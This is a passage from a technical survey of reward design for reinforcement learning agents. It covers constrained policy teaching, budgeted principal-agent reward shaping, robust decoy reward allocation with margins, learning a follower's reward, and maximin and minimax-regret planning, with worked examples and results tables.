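The simplest approach for general problems is to force the best admissible policy anyway. Banihashem and colleagues bound how far this can be from optimal. Let Δ be the difference in original score between the best policy overall and the best admissible one, and let Φ be the cost of the optimal surrogate solution plus λ times the original score it gives up relative to the best policy. Then

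(λ + (1 − γ)/2) · Δ ≤ Φ ≤ (λ + 1/μ_min) · Δ + (ε/μ_min) · √(|S||A|).

Forcing the best admissible policy achieves the upper bound. With λ = 0, γ = 0.9 and μ_min = 0.01, the two multiples of Δ are 0.05 and 100, so the guarantee is weak.

The second approach, QGreedy, uses the action values Q of the best policy under the original reward to look for the admissible policy whose largest loss of Q in any state it visits is as small as possible. It first finds the permitted action with the smallest loss in each state, and then the state where this smallest loss is greatest. An admissible policy can have a smaller maximum loss only by avoiding that state. QGreedy therefore deletes the state, along with every action that might lead there and every state left without actions, and repeats the calculation. It stops when it has deleted a possible starting state, and returns the policy from the round with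 the smallest maximum loss. Each round deletes at least one state, so there are at most |S| rounds.

Similar upper and lower bounds hold for QGreedy, with the loss it minimises in place of Δ. At λ = 0 the upper multiple is √|S| instead of 1/μ_min, so with 100 states and the other numbers as before, the upper multiple is 200 times the lower one instead of 2,000 times. But QGreedy does not account for λ or the policy's overall score.

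Constrain & Optimize, the algorithm that Banihashem and colleagues recommend, searches for a compromise between score and cost:

1. Start with the best admissible policy and compute the approximate cost of forcing it.
2. Go through the states that the current policy visits, beginning with those where its action loses the most Q compared with the best policy.
3. In each of these states, provisionally forbid the current action. Find the best-scoring policy that remains, and compute the cost of forcing it.
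4. If the new policy has a lower value of cost minus λ times original score, adopt it, make the ban permanent and go back to step 2. Otherwise lift the ban and try the next state.
5. Stop when no state yields an improvement, and return the reward that forces the current policy.

Each candidate requires solving one planning problem and one convex program. A pass tries at most |S| candidates, and every successful pass permanently removes at least one state-action pair, so the search halts after at most about |S|²|A| candidates. This bound is polynomial, but solving thousands of convex programs may still be slow. The result is never worse than forcing the best admissible policy, because the search starts from that solution and accepts only improvements.

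The search can still miss the optimum. Suppose three permitted routes leave the start, and the agent has no other choices. The search begins with the best-scoring route and tries banning it, which yields the second best. If forcing the second route has a higher cost, the search rejects the ban and stops, even if the third route has by far the lowest cost. More generally, the search changes one state at a time and considers only the best-scoring policy after each ban, so it misses improvements that need two bans at once. It also never lifts a permanent ban. Given the hardness theorem, any fast method can be expected to have some failures of this kind.

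### Results in three small environments

Banihashem and colleagues compared the approaches in three navigation tasks, using γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1. Reaching a goal returns the agent to the start.

In the cliff task, reaching the goal gives a reward of 20, every other step gives a reward of -1, and the designer forbids moves onto the cliff edge. The action hacking task has goals worth 50, 10 and 5, and the designer forbids the action that leads to the 50 because an attacker might tamper with it. In the grass and mud task, the agent gets 10 for each step on grass that the designer would like to preserve, and each of the two goals gives 50. The table gives the surrogate objective, where lower is better.

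| Task | Best admissible policy | QGreedy | Constrain & Optimize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Action hacking | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

The differences between these values are meaningful, but their ratios are not, because adding 1 to every reward would lower every entry by 1 without changing the problem.

In the cliff task, the local search keeps the best admissible policy, which stays away from the edge and takes a longer path to the goal. Under QGreedy, the agent moves back and forth forever between the start and the square below it. No move in this loop loses much Q-value, but the agent never reaches the goal.

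The local search gains the most in the action hacking task, where it improves on the best admissible policy by 11.14. It sends the agent to the least valuable goal, worth 5, instead of the one worth 10. An agent that heads the other way has a 20% chance of slipping onto a branch where it can reach the forbidden 50, and making it turn away there requires a large change to the reward. Sending it to the goal worth 5 mainly requires making up the difference between 5 and 10. In the grass and mud task, the search also switches to a different goal, which gives the agent a lower score but requires a smaller change to the reward.

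Banihashem and colleagues also varied ε from 0 to 1 and λ from 0 to 10. A larger λ favours the best admissible policy because that policy has the highest original score available. A larger ε raises the cost of forcing that policy faster than it raises the costs for QGreedy and the local search.

These small tests show that choosing the policy with cost in mind can reduce that cost a lot, and that neither simple approach is reliable, since each beats the other at least once. The local search is guaranteed by construction to do no worse than the best admissible policy, so that result is not evidence in its favour. Its lead over QGreedy is more informative because it is not guaranteed. All the comparisons are with other approximate methods, so the distance from the true optimum is unknown. The agent also knows the transition probabilities exactly and computes its policy from them, whereas an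 agent that learns by trial and error might fall short by more than ε.

### Beyond tables

Constrain & Optimize works only when the designer can list every state, and Banihashem and colleagues leave larger problems to future work. Methods that scale tend to drop one of the two requirements that make the problem hard, either that the change to the reward be as small as possible or that every near-optimal policy be admissible.

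Flat penalties give up the first. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how large a penalty C an agent should receive at every step after it enters an unsafe state, which it can then never leave. Suppose that ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within H steps. The unsafe action can earn at most r_max for H steps and −C from then on, whereas a safe one guarantees at least r_min for ever. Comparing the two shows that

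C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

is enough to make an optimal policy always act safely. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 100, C must exceed about 1.7.

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest one-off penalty that makes optimal policies minimise the probability of ending in an unsafe state, whatever the task. They want a small penalty because too large a one slows learning. Their formula multiplies the range of the rewards by D/C, where D is the longest expected time until the task ends and C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. They present this as an exact threshold, but a smaller penalty is sometimes enough. For example, an agent one step away from both a safe goal with a reward of 1 and an unsafe state with a reward of 0 needs no penalty, while the formula gives 1. In practice, the agent estimates the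 penalty while learning, as the difference between the highest and lowest values it has seen. This estimate leaves out C, so the guarantee does not carry over to environments with much randomness. Using it, a simulated robot with continuous controls learned to reach its goal while avoiding hazards that agents trained with standard constraint-based methods often hit.

De Cooman and Suykens (2024), in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, replace the fixed penalty with one that training adjusts. The designer states constraints, such as an upper limit on how often the agent may take an action in a given state. Each constraint limits the share of time the agent spends on particular states and actions in the occupancy version of the planning problem, and corresponds to a change in the reward in the value version. Their algorithm learns these changes along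 with the policy, and it handles continuous states and actions. However, it enforces the constraints only on the policy being trained, so other policies that score nearly as well under the final reward may violate them.

Some related methods change the reward mainly to speed up learning. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) designs sparse, easily interpreted rewards and ensures that any policy optimal under the new reward was already optimal under the original one. To handle large state spaces, the designer groups similar states, for instance in a task where an agent moves along a continuous line to fetch a key and then reach a goal. The optimality constraint protects the original task, but it also prevents the designer from steering the agent away from an action that the original reward favours.

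Another approach is bilevel optimisation, in which an outer algorithm adjusts the reward while an inner one trains the agent on it. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward shaping in this form, with the outer level tuning the parameters of an added reward so that the resulting policy performs well on the true task. In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a leader pays several followers to change their policies and tries to achieve its own goal while paying as little as possible. The leader's objective is generally non-concave, so there may be many local optima, as there are for Constrain & Optimize. The test environment is again a small grid.

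## Choosing a reward with a margin for errors about the follower

So far the designer has known which behaviour is acceptable and has looked for the smallest reward change that ensures it. A designer with a fixed budget instead knows how much it can add to the follower's reward and wants the best outcome it can get within that limit, as measured by its own reward function.

Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, treat this as a Stackelberg game, a game in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds to it. The designer offers a non-negative bonus for each state-action pair, and the bonuses may add up to at most B. The follower then adopts a deterministic policy that is optimal for its own reward plus the bonuses:

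maximise over the bonuses the designer's payoff from π,
subject to π being optimal for the follower's reward plus the bonuses, and the bonuses totalling at most B.

The budget covers the bonuses on offer, whether or not the follower ever collects them.

In one of their examples nothing is random, so a policy is just a path. Three of the paths pay as follows:

| Path | Follower's payoff | Designer's payoff |
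| --- | --- | --- |
| The follower's favourite | 8 | 2 |
| A compromise | 7 | 3.5 |
| The designer's favourite | 6 | 5 |

With a budget of 1, the designer's best option is to add a bonus of 1 to the last step of the compromise path. The follower now gets 8 from either of the first two paths. The designer gets 3.5 if the follower takes the compromise path, but only 2 if it stays with the path it originally preferred. Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that the follower breaks ties in the designer's favour. They acknowledge that this loses generality but consider it easy to remedy.

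### What a polynomial-time method can achieve

This problem is NP-hard, by a reduction from the knapsack problem similar to the one Zhang and Parkes used for policy teaching. Ben-Porat and colleagues give approximation algorithms for two special classes of problem, both of which are also NP-hard to solve exactly. One algorithm, STAR, is for stochastic trees, in which each state has only one parent but chance may decide which child comes next. It works because an efficient bonus only compensates the follower, who in the example above ends up with 8 whether or not the designer pays. The value of each branch to the follower is therefore known before the designer decides how to spend money there, and the price of an action is its shortfall from the follower's best action in that state. STAR works upwards from the leaves, computing the most the designer can obtain from each state with each (rounded)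 amount of money.

STAR's solution is at least as good for the designer as the optimum for budget B, but it may spend up to (1 + α)B. With k children per state, it runs in time on the order of |A||S|k(|S|/α)³. Halving the permitted overspend α multiplies this bound by 8, and doubling the number of states multiplies it by 16.

The other algorithm, DFAR, handles deterministic processes that end after H steps and in which a state may have several parents, so the method for trees fails. It keeps a rounded record of the best combinations of the follower's and designer's payoffs. With a budget of B + Hε, it gets within Hε of the best payoff available with budget B. Its running time is of order |S||A|(H²/ε)·log(|A|H/ε). If all rewards are multiples of ε, the solution is exact.

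These results don't cover general Markov decision processes with both chance and shared states. Even with a faster algorithm, nearly identical bonuses can give the designer very different payoffs. In the example, a bonus of 0.999 is worthless, a bonus of 1 works only with the follower's goodwill, and a bonus of 1.001 would work but is over budget.

### Regions and margins

Wu and colleagues look for a budget allocation that avoids such an edge. In their network-security case, the defender chooses a non-negative reward x(s) for each decoy, totaling at most C, and earns 1 if the intruder ends up at a decoy and 0 otherwise. Let v* be the highest payoff the defender can get within the budget if the intruder breaks ties in the defender's favor.

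In one small grid, the designer can allocate a reward x to a single decoy. If x = 1, the follower is indifferent between a path to the decoy and a path that earns the designer nothing. With a budget of 1, x = 1 is the only optimal allocation, and the designer earns 1 if the follower goes to the decoy and 0 if it takes the other path. With a budget of 2, the designer can set x = 2, so the follower strictly prefers the decoy and would still go there if it valued the decoy at anything above 1.

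More generally, Wu and colleagues define the allocation region of an occupancy measure ψ as the set of all allocations under which ψ is optimal for the follower. In the grid, the region for walking to the decoy is x ≥ 1. A region is always convex, because the conditions for ψ to do at least as well as every alternative are linear inequalities in x. The region is called optimal if ψ also earns the designer v*. An allocation is an interior point with margin c if it stays in the region under every change whose absolute values add up to at most c. In the grid, x = 2 has margin 1 and x = 1 has no margin.

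When there are several decoys, the margin must cover the sum of the errors about them. A margin of 0.1 covers an error of 0.1 about one decoy, or of 0.05 about each of two, but not an error of 0.1 about both.

### What the margin guarantees

Suppose x is an interior point of an optimal region, with margin c, and the time a rival policy spends at some decoy differs by D from the time the intended policy spends there. Changing that decoy's reward by c in the rival's favour improves the rival by cD relative to the intended policy. The intended policy must still be at least as good after this change, so under x the rival is worse for the follower by at least cD. A rival that ties with the intended policy under x must therefore spend the same time as the intended policy at every decoy, so the designer's payoff is v* however the follower breaks ties.

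If the follower misperceives the decoys' rewards as x + δ, and the absolute values of the entries of δ sum to less than c, then x + δ is still inside the region, so the designer still gets v* under any tie-breaking. This guarantee covers only errors about the decoys. In the one-decoy grid, for example, a follower who thinks the competing path is worth 2.5 will ignore a decoy worth 2, whatever its margin.

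A follower may also fail to optimise fully. The guarantee then depends on b, the gap in the follower's payoff between its best deterministic policies and the next best one. Any behaviour is a mixture of deterministic policies, and putting weight on policies outside the best group lowers the follower's payoff by at least b times that weight. A follower whose payoff is within η of its best therefore puts a weight of at most η/b on those policies. Since the designer's payoff is never negative, the designer still gets at least (1 − η/b)v*.

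Wu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a standard model of bounded rationality, in which the follower maximises its reward plus a temperature τ times the randomness (entropy) of its actions. A higher τ means a more erratic follower. If b is a gap in score, the designer gets at least

(1 − 2τ·ln|A| / b) · v*.

(They measure b in unscaled totals, which adds a factor of 1 − γ to the denominator.) With four actions and a gap of 0.1, the designer is guaranteed 97% of v* at τ = 0.001 and 72% at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.1 the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

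This bound can be weak even when the margin is wide. Suppose the follower can reach the same decoy by a slight detour that barely affects the designer. The detour is a different policy with nearly the same payoff for the follower, so b is tiny and the bound is poor, even though the designer's real loss would be small.

### When such an allocation exists

An optimal interior-point allocation exists exactly when the designer can reach v* without spending the whole budget.

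One direction is easy to show because, at an interior point, the designer can lower a decoy's reward slightly without changing the follower's behaviour, so it was offering more reward than it needed to.

For the other direction, suppose an allocation reaches v* with some of the budget left over, and add a small amount δ to every decoy. Since the designer earns 1 for each unit of time the follower spends at a decoy, this adds exactly δ times the designer's payoff to the follower's payoff, so the follower now breaks any former tie in the designer's favor. Every policy that is then optimal for the follower earns the designer v*. To finish the proof, Wu and colleagues show that whenever some optimal allocation is safe against bad tie-breaking, an interior-point allocation also exists.

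The condition is mild because the follower has finitely many deterministic policies. v* therefore rises with the budget in a finite number of steps, and the condition fails only at budgets where a step occurs. In the one-decoy grid, the only such budget is 1. But the theorem guarantees only that the margin is positive, not that it is large. With a budget of 1.001, the designer has an interior-point allocation with a margin of 0.001, which is little use if the designer has misjudged the follower by 5%.

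### The mixed-integer program

The designer's payoff is linear in the occupancy measure ψ, and the limits on the allocation x are linear too. The hard constraint is that ψ must be optimal for the follower, whose reward Rₓ depends on x. Written out, the follower's payoff multiplies x by ψ, which is not linear. The optimality conditions of the planning problem avoid this product. They combine the flow constraints on ψ with the inequalities V(s) ≥ Rₓ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) on the state values, and add the either-or condition, called complementarity, that ψ(s, a) is 0 wherever the inequality is strict. A standard way to make complementarity linear is to give each pair a variable z(s, a) that must be 0 or 1, and to require

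ψ(s, a) ≤ z(s, a) and V(s) − Rₓ(s, a) − γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) ≤ M·(1 − z(s, a)),

where M is a number larger than the left side can ever be. If z is 1, the pair's inequality must hold with equality. If z is 0, the follower spends no time there. Maximising the designer's payoff under these constraints is the standard method, and it yields v* along with some optimal allocation.

The robust method takes v* from the standard one and then looks for the allocation with the largest margin c. Taken literally, the definition of a margin involves infinitely many possible errors. But the set of errors whose absolute values total at most c is a polytope, whose corners are the errors that put the whole of c on one decoy, either upwards or downwards. Since the allocation region is convex, it contains the polytope if it contains the corners. The program therefore requires the same ψ to be optimal under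 x + c and x − c for each decoy in turn, which takes two copies of the optimality conditions per decoy, each with its own state values:

maximise c subject to ψ earning the designer v*, and ψ being optimal for the follower at every corner.

The copies make the program longer but need not add any 0–1 variables. They all constrain the same ψ, so they can share one z for each state-action pair. A six-by-six grid with four actions has 144 pairs. With two decoys there are four copies of the conditions, which gives 576 inequalities on the state values but only 144 of the 0–1 variables, which make the problem hard.

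The program also does not need to consider randomised policies for the follower separately, because Wu and colleagues prove that if the region of a randomised optimal policy contains an interior point, so does the region of some deterministic one.

### Payoffs and running times

Wu and colleagues compared the two methods in three simulated environments, each with a budget of 4 and real targets worth 1. Two are grids, one with two decoys and the other with three, where a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips sideways. The third is a network-security attack graph with 13 nodes, one real target and two decoys. For example, an intruder who takes the first action at the entrance reaches one node with probability 0.7 and each of three others with probability 0.1.

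To test for bad ties, they computed the designer's worst payoff when the follower may choose any policy within a small tolerance of its best. They also computed the designer's payoff against followers with various temperatures. Each cell gives the standard method's result first, then the robust method's.

| Follower | Six-by-six grid | Ten-by-ten grid | Attack graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal, ties broken well | 0.433 / 0.433 | 0.495 / 0.495 | 0.655 / 0.655 |
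| Worst choice within 0.000001 of optimal | 0.396 / 0.432 | 0.494 / 0.495 | 0.248 / 0.655 |
| Worst choice within 0.001 of optimal | 0.107 / 0.379 | 0.491 / 0.494 | 0.247 / 0.654 |
| Temperature 0.001 | 0.324 / 0.433 | 0.495 / 0.495 | 0.446 / 0.655 |
| Temperature 0.01 | 0.335 / 0.429 | 0.484 / 0.489 | 0.446 / 0.655 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.0009 / 0.0013 | 0.0002 / 0.0012 | 0.407 / 0.583 |

The attack graph gives the clearest result. The standard method put 1.218 on one decoy and nothing on the other, leaving most of the budget unused. When the intruder broke ties against the designer, the designer's payoff fell by more than half. The robust method used the whole budget, with 2.667 on one decoy and 1.333 on the other, and the payoff barely fell. In the larger grid the two methods barely differ, possibly because the standard method found an interior point by chance, though rounding errors make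 it hard to tell.

The existence proof suggests repairing the standard solution by dividing the unspent budget equally among the decoys, which avoids solving another integer program. In the attack graph, this gives 2.609 and 1.391, close to the robust allocation. The result is safe against unfavorable tie-breaking by the follower, but the method doesn't guarantee the size of the margin.

At a temperature of 0.1, both methods fail in the grids. In the smaller grid, no allocation could have done much better, because even a designer who knew the temperature would get only 0.0013. In the larger grid, that designer would get 0.194, about 160 times what the robust allocation gets. The robust method protects against small departures from rationality, but a designer facing a very erratic follower is better off modelling the follower's behaviour.

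The only experimental results for misperceived rewards are the margins, which are 0.087 in the smaller grid, 0.061 in the larger grid and 1.333, a third of the budget, in the attack graph. The larger decoy in the smaller grid is worth 2.122, so the guarantee no longer holds if the follower misjudges that decoy by just over 4%. In the larger grid the limit is just under 3%. These are the largest margins available to a designer who insists on the full v*. A designer who accepted a slightly lower payoff might get a much larger margin, but the program does not search for such rewards.

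Wu and colleagues found the margin by bisection. They proposed a value of c, checked whether any allocation achieved it, and halved the interval accordingly, usually 10 to 20 times. On a laptop, each check took between 0.2 and 354 seconds for the smaller grid and between 1.9 and 85 seconds for the larger one. The slowest checks tended to be for margins slightly too large to achieve. The smaller grid could take longer because the size of a mixed-integer program is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve.

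Wu and colleagues describe the extra computation over the standard method as insignificant. Their running times do not establish this because they cover only the checks, not the standard method. The robust method must solve the standard program before running all the checks.

### Designers who care about more than decoys

The guarantee against bad ties relied on the designer caring only about how long the follower spends at the decoys. Without that assumption, ties can still hurt the designer, as an example on a four-by-four grid shows. The designer wants the follower to pass through a certain square, but can place a reward only in a different one, where the follower's walk ends. Two routes lead to the reward, and only one crosses the square the designer cares about. The follower has no other source of reward and does not discount, so it is indifferent between the routes. A reward of 0.5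 is an interior-point allocation, because the follower will walk to it even if it misjudges the reward's size. The designer still gets either 1 or 0, depending on which route the follower takes.

For a general designer reward, Wu and colleagues therefore require a margin in the whole reward function. The intended policy must remain optimal for the follower under any changes to the state-action rewards, as long as the absolute changes total at most c. No other behaviour can then tie with the intended policy, because it would spend more or less time at some state-action pair, and a slight change to that pair's reward would make the other behaviour strictly better.

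All three guarantees carry over. The one for misperceived rewards becomes stronger, because it now covers errors about the follower's original reward as well as about what the designer added. However, a designer who can change only a few rewards may be unable to create such a margin. In the four-by-four grid, a margin is impossible with any budget, because the two routes tie regardless of the reward at the end. Wu and colleagues leave open exactly when a margin is possible.

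### Learning the follower's reward

A margin can absorb small errors about the follower. A designer who initially knows little about what the follower wants can instead learn from its responses if they interact more than once.

Ma, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, improve the incentive without inferring the follower's reward. They assume the follower randomises, choosing better actions more often, so a small change in the incentive causes a small change in its behaviour. This avoids the jumps in behaviour that make the problem hard with a perfectly rational follower, and it gives the designer's payoff a gradient. The designer can estimate this gradient from the follower's observed policy and adjust the incentive to raise the payoff. The procedure converges to a local optimum, which may not be the best incentive overall.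 Ma and colleagues tested it on a small transition system and a grid.

When several explanations fit the follower's behaviour, the designer may want to choose incentives that help distinguish between them. In *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025), the follower belongs to one of several known types, each with its own reward and its own valuation of payments. The designer publishes a single set of payments for all types and tries to choose payments that would make them respond differently, while keeping the cost down.

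Watching how a follower responds to one policy may not show the leader how it would respond to another. Rangers who always patrol a park in the same way, for instance, learn how poachers rank their options against that patrol. But poachers with quite different motives might rank those options identically, and then react differently to a new patrol. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study one-step games in which a leader commits to a randomised policy and the follower responds. They prove that in at least one such game, no method that observes the follower's responses to only one leader policy can reliably bring the leader's loss below a fixed amount, even with unlimited data.

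Their algorithm deliberately varies the leader's policy. After each response, it re-estimates the follower's reward, which it assumes is a weighted sum of d known features, and then picks the policy whose outcome should reveal the most about the weights. After K rounds, the leader's expected loss from relying on the learned reward is of order √(d/K), up to logarithmic factors, so halving the loss takes about four times as many rounds. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the method roughly matched or beat every alternative, including some that had the advantage of observing the two sides already playing an equilibrium.

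The guarantee requires a warm-up phase whose length grows exponentially with the follower's rationality. The main factor in that length is e²ˣ, where x is the largest allowed size of the reward weights divided by the temperature. This factor is about 7 at x = 1 and about 22,000 at x = 5. A nearly rational follower picks the same action almost every time, so it reveals little about how it ranks the others. The designer learns mainly from the follower's mistakes here, although such mistakes cost it money in the network experiments. Bergerault and colleagues note that the algorithm also runs with a short warm-up or none. Extending it to problems with many states, like those of Wu and colleagues, remains an open problem.

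An incentive chosen to learn about the agents may be a poor incentive. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) combines learning and incentive design in one process and measures the planner's total shortfall relative to a planner who knew the agents' types from the start. The learning planner deliberately varies the incentives and reduces this variation over time. The total shortfall then grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero.

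A follower who knows that the leader is learning may try to mislead it. In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026), the leader announces in advance how it will estimate the follower's private type and how the estimate will affect future incentives. A short-sighted follower responds only to the current offer, while a far-sighted one also considers how its response will change the leader's estimate, and may accept a worse outcome today for better incentives later. For example, an employee might turn down an acceptable bonus for an unpopular shift so that the employer concludes it must offer more next time.

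## Planning for every reward in a known set

In the simplest case, an agent that is unsure of its reward knows a set of possible rewards that includes the true one and learns nothing more about the reward while it acts. This set may come from a designer's stated bounds, from observed behaviour or from knowledge of how an attacker altered the reward.

A policy's score varies over the set, so the agent needs a criterion for comparing policies. A policy with occupancy measure ψ has score ψ·R under reward R. Its worst-case score is the lowest ψ·R over the set, and the maximin policy has the highest worst-case score. A policy's regret under R is V(R) − ψ·R, where V(R) is the best score any policy achieves under R. The minimax-regret policy has the smallest maximum regret over the set.

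Suppose the true reward is either R₁ or R₂, and the agent has three policies, X, Y and Z.

| Choice | Score under R₁ | Score under R₂ | Worst-case score | Maximum regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Z | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| X with probability 1/3, otherwise Z | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| X with probability 5/6, otherwise Z | 8.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 1.67 |

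If the agent has to pick one of the three, Y is the maximin choice and X is the minimax-regret choice. If it can randomise, mixtures of X and Z raise the best worst-case score to 10/3 and lower the smallest maximum regret to 5/3. No mixture can improve on these values, because with weights of 1/6 on R₁ and 5/6 on R₂, the weighted average score is 10/3 for X and Z and 3 for Y, and the average regret is 5/3 for X and Z and 2 for Y.

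The mixture's occupancy measure is a weighted average of those of X and Z, so it satisfies the flow constraints. Some policy that randomises state by state therefore has this same occupancy measure, and the agent can follow it instead of tossing a coin at the start to choose between X and Z.

### Maximin as one linear program

If the reward set is a short list, maximin planning takes one linear program that maximises z subject to the flow constraints and ψ·R ≥ z for each reward R on the list. A set defined by linear inequalities contains infinitely many rewards, so this program would need infinitely many constraints. Linear programming duality replaces them with a finite number.

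Write the set as all R with CR ≥ d, where each row is one known inequality, such as "staying in B is worth at least 1". Multiply the inequalities by non-negative weights y and add them up. If the weights satisfy Cᵀy = ψ, the left side of the sum is exactly ψ·R, which proves that the policy scores at least d·y under every reward in the set. The duality theorem for linear programs states that the best proof of this kind gives the exact worst-case score. The agent can therefore search for the policy and the proof together:

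maximise d·y over ψ and y,
subject to the flow constraints on ψ, Cᵀy = ψ and y ≥ 0.

Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, derive a program of this form for sets that constrain each state's rewards separately, though the duality argument works for any bounded polytope. If the agent knows only a lower and an upper bound for each reward, it can simply plan as if every reward equaled its lower bound. Shares of time are never negative, so no rewards within the bounds can give a policy a worse result.

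Even a single linear program can be slow to solve on large problems. In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, McMahan, Gordon and Blum planned routes for a robot playing laser tag against an opponent with hidden sensors, where each sensor placement gives a different cost function. Their double oracle algorithm starts with one route and one placement and solves the small game between them. It then adds the robot's best route against the opponent's current mixture of placements, and the opponent's best placement against the robot's current mixture of routes, and repeats until neither side can improve. Finding the robot's best route is an ordinary shortest-path problem. On a 54-by-45 grid with 32 placements, the algorithm took 1.9 seconds and the full linear program took 56.8. On a 135-by-113 grid with 92 placements, the times were 18.3 and 8,713 seconds, although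 a shortage of memory accounted for part of the linear program's time.

### Why regret is harder

To find the maximum regret of a policy, an imagined adversary has to choose two things, the reward R and the rival policy g that does best under it:

maximum regret of ψ = max over g and R of g·R − ψ·R.

The term g·R multiplies two unknowns, so this is not a linear program. V(R) is the largest of many linear functions of R, so it is convex in R, and so is the regret of a fixed policy. A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, but it may have many lower local maxima at other corners. Checking every corner is feasible only if there are few. With separate bounds on 50 rewards, the set has 2⁵⁰ corners, about 10¹⁵.

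Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, according to Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010). The usual shortcut in planning, working backwards one decision at a time, does not seem to help because it would give the adversary too much power by letting it pick a different reward at each step.

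### Adding rivals as needed

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2009, avoid listing every corner by generating constraints one at a time. Their algorithm keeps a short list of pairs, each consisting of a rival g and a reward R, and alternates between two problems:

1. Find the policy ψ with the smallest maximum regret δ against the pairs on the list. This is a linear program.
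2. Find the pair that gives ψ the most regret. If this regret is no more than δ, stop. Otherwise add the pair to the list.

In the example with three policies, suppose the agent begins with Z. The worst pair is R₁ with X as the rival, which gives a regret of 10. The agent adds that pair to the list and switches to X, which has no regret against that pair. The worst pair is now R₂ with Z as the rival, which gives a regret of 2. With both pairs on the list, the agent finds the 5/6 mixture and δ = 5/3. No pair gives more regret than 5/3, so the algorithm stops.

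δ is a lower bound on the true minimax regret, and the regret found in step 2 is an upper bound. If an agent stops early, the difference between them limits how far it can be from the optimum. In random problems with ten states and five actions, this difference shrank quickly at first.

Step 2 is the bottleneck. Regan and Boutilier write it as a mixed-integer linear program that uses a 0–1 variable for each state-action pair to describe the rival's policy. They found exact solutions feasible only for small problems. Letting these variables take fractional values made the step much faster and caused an average error in minimax regret of well under 10%. With fractional values, however, the algorithm may miss the worst pair of rival policy and reward, so the true regret can be higher than the computed one.

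### Listing the policies that could be optimal

A policy is nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward in the set. If the set in the example contains R₁, R₂ and every average of the two, X and Z are nondominated but Y is not, even though Y was the maximin choice without mixing. The adversary's best rival is always nondominated, because it is optimal for the reward the adversary picks.

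An agent with a complete list g₁, g₂, … of nondominated policies can compute minimax regret without any 0–1 variables. Once a rival is fixed, finding the worst reward is a linear program, and its dual gives an upper bound on the regret in the same way as before. The whole problem becomes

minimise δ subject to the flow constraints on ψ and, for each gᵢ,
Cᵀzᵢ = ψ − gᵢ, −d·zᵢ ≤ δ and zᵢ ≥ 0.

Xu and Mannor's 2009 version represents ψ as a mixture of the listed policies, and Regan and Boutilier replaced the mixture with the flow constraints. Both versions scale poorly to long lists. Xu and Mannor's took more than 100 seconds once there were over 1,000 nondominated policies, in problems with only three to seven states. Using the list inside constraint generation was faster. This approach solves a tiny linear program for each listed rival to find the worst pair, and it took roughly a tenth as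 long as the mixed-integer method.

These times leave out the work of making the list, which Regan and Boutilier do with a witness search. For each policy already found, the search considers every one-off departure, in which the agent takes a different action once and then returns to the policy. The search then uses a linear program to find a reward, called a witness, under which the departure beats every policy on the list. If one exists, the search adds the optimal policy for that reward to the list. When no departure has a witness, the list is complete.

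The search takes time polynomial in the size of the problem and the length of the list, but the list may be very long. Its length depends mostly on how many reward values are unknown. When the reward depended on two yes-or-no attributes, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies only from 3.5 to 11.3. Adding attributes at 64 states had a much larger effect:

| Yes-or-no attributes in the reward | Unknown reward values | Nondominated policies | Time to list them |
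| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2.05 | 1.1 seconds |
| 2 | 4 | 10.2 | 4.6 seconds |
| 3 | 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, use the fact that each nondominated policy is optimal on its own flat-sided region of the reward set. The inequalities a reward must satisfy for the policy to be optimal give the faces of that region. The algorithm looks for a reward on the other side of each face, finds the optimal policy there, and continues until it finds no new regions. The witness search compares each departure with the whole list of policies, but this algorithm's linear programs don't grow with the list. Its total time is therefore proportional to the length of the list.

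An approximate version follows random straight lines through the reward set and collects the policies it finds along them. Oh and Kim compared the time this took to bring the error in minimax regret below 1% with the time a witness search took to reach the same accuracy.

| States | Dimension of the reward set | Nondominated policies | Random lines | Witness search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
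| 16 | 2 | 30.5 | 0.3 s | 2.6 s |
| 32 | 3 | 716 | 4.0 s | not within 20 min |
| 64 | 3 | 1,252 | 26.2 s | not within 20 min |
| 64 | 4 | 10,697 | 32.5 s | not within 20 min |

In the largest problems, the random lines needed only 842 of the 10,697 policies. The witness search, which chooses its policies more carefully, needed 56 policies and 147 seconds to get within 10% on these problems, whereas the random lines needed 575 policies and 19 seconds. A shorter list makes every later regret calculation faster.

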